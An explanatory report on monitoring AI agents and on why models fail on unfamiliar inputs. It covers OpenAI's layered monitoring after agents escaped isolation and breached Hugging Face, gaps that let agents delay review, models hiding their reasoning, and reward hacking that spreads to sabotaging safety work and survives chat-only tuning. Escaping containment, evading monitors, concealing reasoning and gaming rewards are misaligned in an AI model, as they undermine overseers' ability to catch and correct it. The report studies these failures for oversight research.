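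Investigating a confirmed alert can be expensive too. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team used AI models for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000. The team then had to consider whether those models were describing the agents' actions truthfully.

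### OpenAI's system in October 2026

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 29 October, is the fullest account of a working pipeline. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) had described an earlier system in March, which OpenAI used on its own coding agents. A model read each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones to people. OpenAI said the monitor flagged everything its employees had reported, and more. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that this was a weak test, since employees report only what they notice, and asked how well the monitor caught behaviour designed to escape it.

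The July incident exposed a simpler gap. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about the October post, the trouble began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The company then widened the system considerably. It now has four layers:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
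| 0 | Activation probes, which are small, cheap classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's wider history; it can also run code to test the evidence |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript set against network logs and other outside records |

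The first layer reads activations, so the system doesn't rely on outputs alone. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that two kinds of work skip this layer and go straight to the reviewer model. One is reinforcement learning for OpenAI's most advanced models, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The other is employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Monitoring of some of the most sensitive work therefore begins with outputs, including written reasoning.

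OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the reviewer, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Using the assistant's numbers, if the first monitor misses five bad outputs a day, a 5% sample of the unflagged traffic will contain one of them about every four days. If the monitor misses a new kind of fault that occurs a hundred times a day, the sample will contain about five cases every day. So a 5% sample is a poor way to catch individual faults but a decent way to discover a frequent kind that the monitor misses, as long as the reviewer recognises it.

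Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as unauthorised access. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. It also monitors most work with models that it considers more capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says more generally that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

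At OpenAI, the most urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some can pause the work automatically. This applies only where the company has turned on paging. Because the base-rate problem leads to false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from the training of frontier models. It pages them about other traffic during office hours and has turned paging off for internal Codex use. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

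OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through the new system to see what it would have done in July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this result, and OpenAI tested the system on the same incident that had prompted the improvements. A replay can measure when the alert would have gone out, but not how quickly people would have understood it and acted.

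Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. The alert worked, but one success doesn't establish a detection rate, because incidents that the monitors missed may have gone unrecorded.

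OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It found that monitors built on GPT‑5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two sister models, though part of the advantage came from instructions OpenAI had optimised for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company gave no numerical detection rates. Without a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, an outsider can't do the calculation above for OpenAI's system.

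METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system over three weeks in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay its review indefinitely. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. It now reviews frontier training and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its work, and it is moving towards a maximum gap of 30 minutes between reviews. METR and Redwood described the exercise as a pilot and didn't assess the October system, and OpenAI could withhold confidential details from the published summary.

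monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring one at a time. Among the claims are that monitors run in all internal settings, that they would detect a serious case of an agent going rogue, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. OpenAI's published account answers the first of these in some detail and the second hardly at all.

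OpenAI avoids using a monitor's flags as a training signal. If a model earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it, as OpenAI has observed. So when a training example triggers a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This protects the monitor from the over-optimisation that makes reward models unreliable. But because the flag then does nothing to discourage the behaviour, developers have to correct it another way.

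OpenAI's monitoring is more limited for customers. It covers some outside use of the company's most capable models, but OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

### Watching actions and reading reasoning

A monitor that sees only actions doesn't depend on whether the model reports them honestly. It can check whether a file was deleted, whatever the model wrote about it. But many actions are ambiguous. An agent that copies a customer database may be making a backup that somebody asked for or preparing to send the data elsewhere, and the two look the same until the agent sends the data.

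*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, monitors that read an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) do better than those that see only its actions. Longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Even a weak monitor of a strong agent improves when it can read the agent's reasoning, and it then gains more from extra computing time. It also helps to ask the agent follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. The paper concludes that monitors can generally, though not perfectly, detect misbehaviour in today's leading models this way.

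Models' written reasoning may not stay informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls the opportunity to monitor it fragile and recommends doing so alongside other safety methods. OpenAI reports that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Watching actions would still work if written reasoning stopped being informative, so it is best treated as a minimum safeguard. It isn't sufficient on its own, because it may detect a harmful plan only once the harm is under way.

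### Gaps in practice, and a duty in law

Few operators have anything as elaborate as OpenAI's system. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, began studying how operators monitor their systems and what difficulties they face. It held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, presents the results.

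They divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure
- human factors, such as how transparent the system is to the people using it
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts on people's wellbeing

If the system tells a nurse the wrong dose, that is a failure of functionality. It is also a human factors failure if the answer looks so authoritative that nobody on the ward checks it. A team that monitors only its servers could miss both failures.

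Some of the gaps affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted methods and tools, the systems change quickly, and skilled staff are hard to hire. Companies share too little about their data, model components and incidents. More specific gaps include the difficulty of detecting drift, keeping logs when a service runs on several companies' machines, and recognising deceptive behaviour. Participants hadn't settled how often to monitor or how much to leave to automatic checks, and they repeatedly asked for more guidance. The publication catalogues what practitioners and papers report, so it doesn't show how often these gaps cause harm.

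Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The article doesn't specify what share of faults the monitoring must catch, how large a sample to check, or how quickly a fault must be noticed.

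The duty depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### The sepsis alarm in Michigan

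Hospitals faced most of these difficulties years before anyone was monitoring AI agents. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, though there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

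*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, missing the other 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays.

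A common measure of such models is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before relying on the model.

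Those were ordinary patients, before the pandemic. In April 2020, the committee in charge of the same hospital's clinical AI withdrew the model because it was raising so many spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that Covid‑19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many feverish patients had a virus instead. In the terms used earlier, both the inputs and their relation to the right answers had shifted.

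The model's alerts also increased at hospitals outside Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid patient with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

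No one needed a confirmed diagnosis to see this, because the number of alerts is one of the signals available immediately. But the hospital was lucky that the error produced too many alerts. If the new patients had made the model issue too few, staff might have had to review patients' records to find the missed cases.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. STAT reported that October that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it, and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders were an odd basis for prediction, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured how much the original model had depended on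 such clues. When they excluded the scores it gave after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, the model did about as well as chance.

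## Why do models fail on unusual inputs, and why do output checks miss it?

Training adjusts a model until it does well on the examples it receives. On inputs unlike those examples, its behaviour depends on accidents, such as its random starting values and whichever patterns happened to work in training. Output checks miss many of the resulting failures because the wrong answers look much like right ones, and because people build the checks mostly from the same ordinary cases.

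### Many models fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic forecasting model that has only two unknown numbers. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate that difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

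Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day. One forecaster's program settles on $\beta=0.2$ and $D=10$, and another's on $\beta=0.6$ and $D=2$. Both fit the early counts equally well. With $R=\beta D$, the share of people infected at the peak is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

which is 15.3% for the first program and 1.5% for the second. A city of a million people would have to prepare for either 153,000 simultaneous infections or 15,000. When D'Amour and colleagues ran such a program from different starting guesses for $D$, they got widely different epidemics.

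Epidemiologists can narrow the choice with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, and nobody knows what to measure to determine most of them.

### Confidence far from the data

A model can become more confident as inputs become less familiar. Suppose a fraud classifier adds half a point to a message's score for every web link in it, then turns the score $s$ into a probability of fraud with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This formula doesn't measure how far a message is from the training data. A message with four links scores 2, so the classifier is 88% confident that it is a fraud. A library newsletter with 20 links scores 10, which raises the confidence to 99.995%, even if the training data contained no message with more than six links.

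Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result for classifiers built from ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Under a mild condition that normal networks meet, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor makes the classifier's confidence approach 100%. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes linearly. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score with the greatest slope keeps increasing its lead over the others, so the probability of that class approaches 100%.

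The theorem doesn't strictly apply to pictures, because they have a maximum brightness, but the researchers still found high confidence on pictures unlike the training data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence in its top choice was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

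The researchers then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly when shown noise or slight alterations of noise. Confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the error rate on ordinary photographs didn't get worse. Confidence fell to 26% on house numbers, but on photographs of classrooms it went from 74% to 75%. The training corrected the behaviour on inputs like its examples and on some less similar ones, but the classrooms were too different from the noise to benefit.

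Hein and colleagues also proved that other network designs do become uncertain far from their training data, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because it relies on scaling up the input, which can't be done to a sentence. But a high confidence score is not enough to show that a model has met anything similar before.

### Shortcuts

Epic's sepsis model relied partly on a shortcut, doctors' orders for antibiotics. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data for a reason that fails in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe another example, which Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were good evidence in the training photographs because they recorded a doctor's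 opinion. But a clinic that uses the network to help form that opinion will photograph the lesion before anyone has drawn on it.

Testing on more photographs from the same source wouldn't have exposed the fault. The ink was useful information in those photographs, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower, and a developer who chose the highest-scoring network would have chosen one that relied on the ink.

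Models can also rely on many shortcuts in language. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) lists models that answered "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and others that took any text containing the word "cat" to contradict the text before it. It also describes a hypothetical safety test for a talking toy, made up of six requests. The three requests the toy should refuse all contain the word "help", and the three safe ones don't. A model that refuses every request containing "help" would get full marks, but it would still answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb".

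A seventh request could expose this shortcut, but Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave later. That is arguably too strong, because a large and varied test does rule out many shortcuts. However, nobody can list the ones that remain.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

In the surgical ink example, the wrong model scored highest. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where good and bad models score equally well, so chance decides which one the developer gets. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

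To look for this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting values. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, artificially damaged ones, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first trained on about 300 million other images.

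| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation between copies | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
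| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its score on damaged ones, and its score on one type of damage didn't reliably predict its score on another. More data and a larger network made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed.

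The researchers found the same effect in a medical system. They made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies assigned risk almost identically for the four familiar cameras but quite differently for the new one. A hospital comparing these two copies on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

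The researchers also tested BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times, then tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender far more than others, and this difference did not show up in their ordinary test scores.

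### The agent that ran past the coin

The classifiers became less accurate on unfamiliar pictures, but a system that acts can remain skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

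In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour learning one behaviour over the other.

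The researchers also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) later found signs that their own CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

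A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation has to separate wrong goals from plain incompetence. Let $\tau$ be a record of everything the agent did. Langosco and colleagues write $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ for the probability of that record averaged over agents with various goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ for its probability averaged over mechanical policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but, on average,

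$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a tiny grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour both to a policy that went to the right square and to one that went to the wrong square. A policy that got stuck received about 7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments, but the result shows that behaviour can look equally purposeful whether the goal is right or wrong.

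Scores can also mislead by making accidental successes look like partial competence. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A crude program that moved right at random, occasionally jumping or dropping, got it in 55.50%. Most of the trained agent's successes could therefore have been accidents, and the small remainder might only reflect its skill at staying alive.

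In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by other researchers, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. But the researchers already knew that the coin's usual position was the coincidence they had to break. In a maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who had checked only the target's position would have missed this ambiguity between shape and colour.

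### Words that a model has hardly seen

Training barely adjusts some small parts of a language model. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build that list from a separate, smaller collection of text, so it can include tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data. Each token has its own string of numbers in the model, called an embedding. In many models, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, because no example adjusts it.

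In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens in models released up to 2024. They picked tokens with suspicious embeddings, then tested each with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had 556 among its 128,256 tokens. Such tokens can cause made-up or garbled answers, and attackers may be able to use them to get round a model's safeguards.

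GPT-NeoX and OLMo make a natural experiment because they share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's makers built the tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo, which was trained on different text, had 178. Similarly, the token "SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in two later models that borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but didn't count as under-trained in GPT-2 itself.

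A developer can test every token in a language model's vocabulary, which has only tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Land and Bartolo did for OLMo. There are too many possible sentences to test them all, so rare tokens are the easiest kind of unusual input to check.

### Reasoning outside the training distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that breaking a new problem into familiar written steps helps a model only when the problem is close to its training data. They needed to know exactly what was in the training data, so they trained small models from scratch on an artificial task with two operations on strings of letters. The first operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

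On familiar combinations of operations, the models produced a perfect chain of steps and answer every time. When they had seen both operations but not the combination, such as the second operation twice in a row, 0.01% of the chains were perfect. When at least one operation was new, none were. This measure is strict, because one wrong letter makes a chain count as imperfect. The chains for new combinations still scored 0.69 on a scale of textual similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

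When models had to apply the second operation twice, their intermediate reasoning was always correct, but their final answer was almost always wrong. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the first operation followed by the second, then asked for the reverse order. The models wrote the steps in the order they had been trained on, so their reasoning was always wrong, but every answer was right because the order does not affect the result. A monitor would have had to check both the reasoning and the answers to catch the failures in both experiments.

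Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, apparently because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. New data amounting to about 0.015% of the tuning set was generally enough for models to learn an unseen combination quickly.

Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on the average penalty in use:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

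Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average penalty on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible penalty, $\Delta$ measures the difference between the two distributions from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. For entirely new inputs, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$. Any result is then consistent with the bound, including a perfect one, so the evidence for brittleness comes from the experiments.

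Goedecke objects on his blog that the letter task requires only computation, not reasoning. Real reasoning models often write "wait" and try another approach, but they have no reason to do so in this task. He also thinks the models were too small. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after tuning existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on their task, which partly answers his objection about size. They accept that natural language may behave differently, and that nobody outside the companies can measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's secret training data.

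*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Models trained to write out their steps scored well above 90% on out-of-distribution comparison problems. On sorting, they did well on simple problems and worse on more complex ones, while models trained without written steps failed almost completely.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, explain when step-by-step reasoning should carry over. One of their examples is a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and then combines the two to go from English to German. If a chain of reasoning goes wrong, some step must be the first to go wrong, and at that moment the model is still working from correct text. Ten steps that each fail 1% of the time on correct text therefore can't ruin more than 10% of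 the chains. The formal result is

$$R_{\text{task}}\le C\,k\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $R_i$ is the average penalty on step $i$ when the text before it is correct, $k$ is the number of tokens in each step, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $T$.

The guarantee holds only if the model has learned each step in the form the new task uses. If the steps look different from those in training, an extra term appears for every step. This may reconcile the two results. Zhao and colleagues' models had practised both operations, but had never seen an input that requested the second operation twice, so even the familiar step appeared in an unfamiliar setting. Both groups worked mainly with artificial tasks, though Liang and colleagues also found support in school mathematics problems. Neither result gives a failure rate for the largest commercial models.

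### Why the checks miss these failures

The simplest reason output checks miss these failures is that the output looks normal. The house-number picture got a confident label, the CoinRun agent moved skilfully, and the letter models wrote tidy steps. An under-trained token may produce a crash or garbled text, which is easy to catch. But the nurse's tenfold overdose would probably be worded like the correct dose, so a reviewer could find it only by working out the dose independently.

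People also build the checks from ordinary cases. The standard way to evaluate a model is to test it on a randomly chosen part of the data that was set aside, which measures average performance on more data of the same kind. In CoinRun, this would have meant testing on more levels with the coin on the right, and the agent would have passed. A stress test, which deliberately changes the inputs, helps only with changes that somebody has thought of. Results on one stress test may also be a poor guide to results on another, as with the 50 image classifiers and the prompt-injection fix that worked well only on the test it was built for.

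Stanovsky and colleagues compare testing AI systems with crash-testing cars. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will probably protect them at any lower speed, because physics relates crashes at different speeds. We have no similarly strong theory for predicting an assistant's answers in Swahili from its answers in English.

Averages hide the failures that do get into the data. Suppose an assistant makes errors on 1% of requests. An update raises the rate to 50% for one rare kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and changes nothing else. The new overall rate is

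$$0.999\times 1\%+0.001\times 50\%=1.049\%$$

At a million requests a day, this kind of request now leads to 500 wrong answers instead of 10. But in a random sample of 10,000 requests, the expected number of errors rises only from 100 to about 105. Chance alone makes that count vary by about 10 either way, so an increase of 5 would not stand out. The sample would need roughly 165,000 requests for the expected rise to be twice the typical random variation, even if the operator knew the old error rate exactly.

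An operator who suspected this kind of request could check 100 examples of it and find about 50 errors instead of one. But it is hard to know which group to check, and even a known group may have too few examples. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-disease classifier across skin types, but the test set had only 109 images of one type, too few to tell real differences between the copies from chance.

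Finally, a model and its monitor can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as sharing an error.

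Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend. They also found that when one language model judged the answers of others, it gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Using another company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than an operator expects.

In the example above, suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad answers to ordinary requests. At that rate, it would catch 475 of the rare group's 500 daily errors. But if the monitor also misreads the rare requests and catches only 20% of the errors on them, 400 get through. It would still catch about 91% of all the day's errors, because 9,990 of them come from ordinary requests.

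### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco combined several of these problems. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

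Cruise commissioned an investigation, and in January 2024 it released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software had registered the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but didn't classify them as a person or keep track of them, so it didn't register that anyone was under the car.

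Given that picture, pulling over was sensible. Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to do this after a minor side collision, as a careful driver would, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may cause a second collision. But this was a frontal collision with a person, and the right response was to stay still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

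People had written the rule for pulling over, so this part of the failure didn't come from an opaque network. But the rule depended on perception and classification, which failed on the unusual scene. The visible output was a slow, controlled move towards the kerb. A monitor that compared this move with the software's own account of the collision would have found that they matched, because it would have relied on the same mistaken account.

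The car finally stopped when one wheel's speed no longer matched the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. The wheel sensors couldn't detect pedestrians, but their readings didn't depend on the mistaken interpretation of the scene.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. In its recall report, the company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving.

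## Why can behaviour fixed by tuning return in new situations?

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise changed how its cars respond to a collision, and its engineers could check the new response in the code. A developer who tunes a language model has no such rule to read. All the developer sees is that the bad output has stopped on the prompts in the sample. The tendency behind it may have gone, or those prompts may simply no longer bring it out. ("Tendency" here means how often the model misbehaves across a wider range of situations, and implies nothing about intentions.)

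### Two models with the same test results

Suppose that an assistant sometimes cheats on its tasks, and that the rate differs between plain chats and jobs where it has tools to act with. Write $u$ for the rate in chats, $v$ for the rate with tools, and $q$ for the share of requests that come with tools. The overall rate is

$$(1-q)\,u+q\,v$$

If every tuning prompt is a chat, $q$ is 0 and the score depends only on $u$. Tuning can then drive $u$ to zero while $v$ stays at 40%. $v$ may also fall, just as tuning in English can change the answers in Swahili. A model with $v=0$ and a model with $v=40\%$ could give identical answers to every chat prompt, so the developer couldn't tell them apart even with ten times as many chat prompts. The developer needs prompts with tools, or a good reason to expect the improvement to carry over.

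This is the CoinRun problem again, an example of what Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call "the right outputs for the wrong reasons" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that current alignment training assumes that good behaviour reinforced in training will hold in real situations, and that it will still hold once the model has a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps.

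*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that tuning examples alone don't determine a model's values. Before tuning, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about how the model should behave. Two models given identical tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

### Well behaved in chat but not at work

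Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else models pick up when they learn to reward hack in realistic training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid's team first trained models on factual text about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable scoring. The models reliably learned to exploit the scoring, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

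Anthropic's researchers then gave the models ordinary safety tuning based on human preferences, with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports results that closely match the two-rate example. Misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have reported that the misbehaviour was gone, but if an agent had sabotaged 30 jobs in 100 before the tuning, it might still have sabotaged 21 afterwards.

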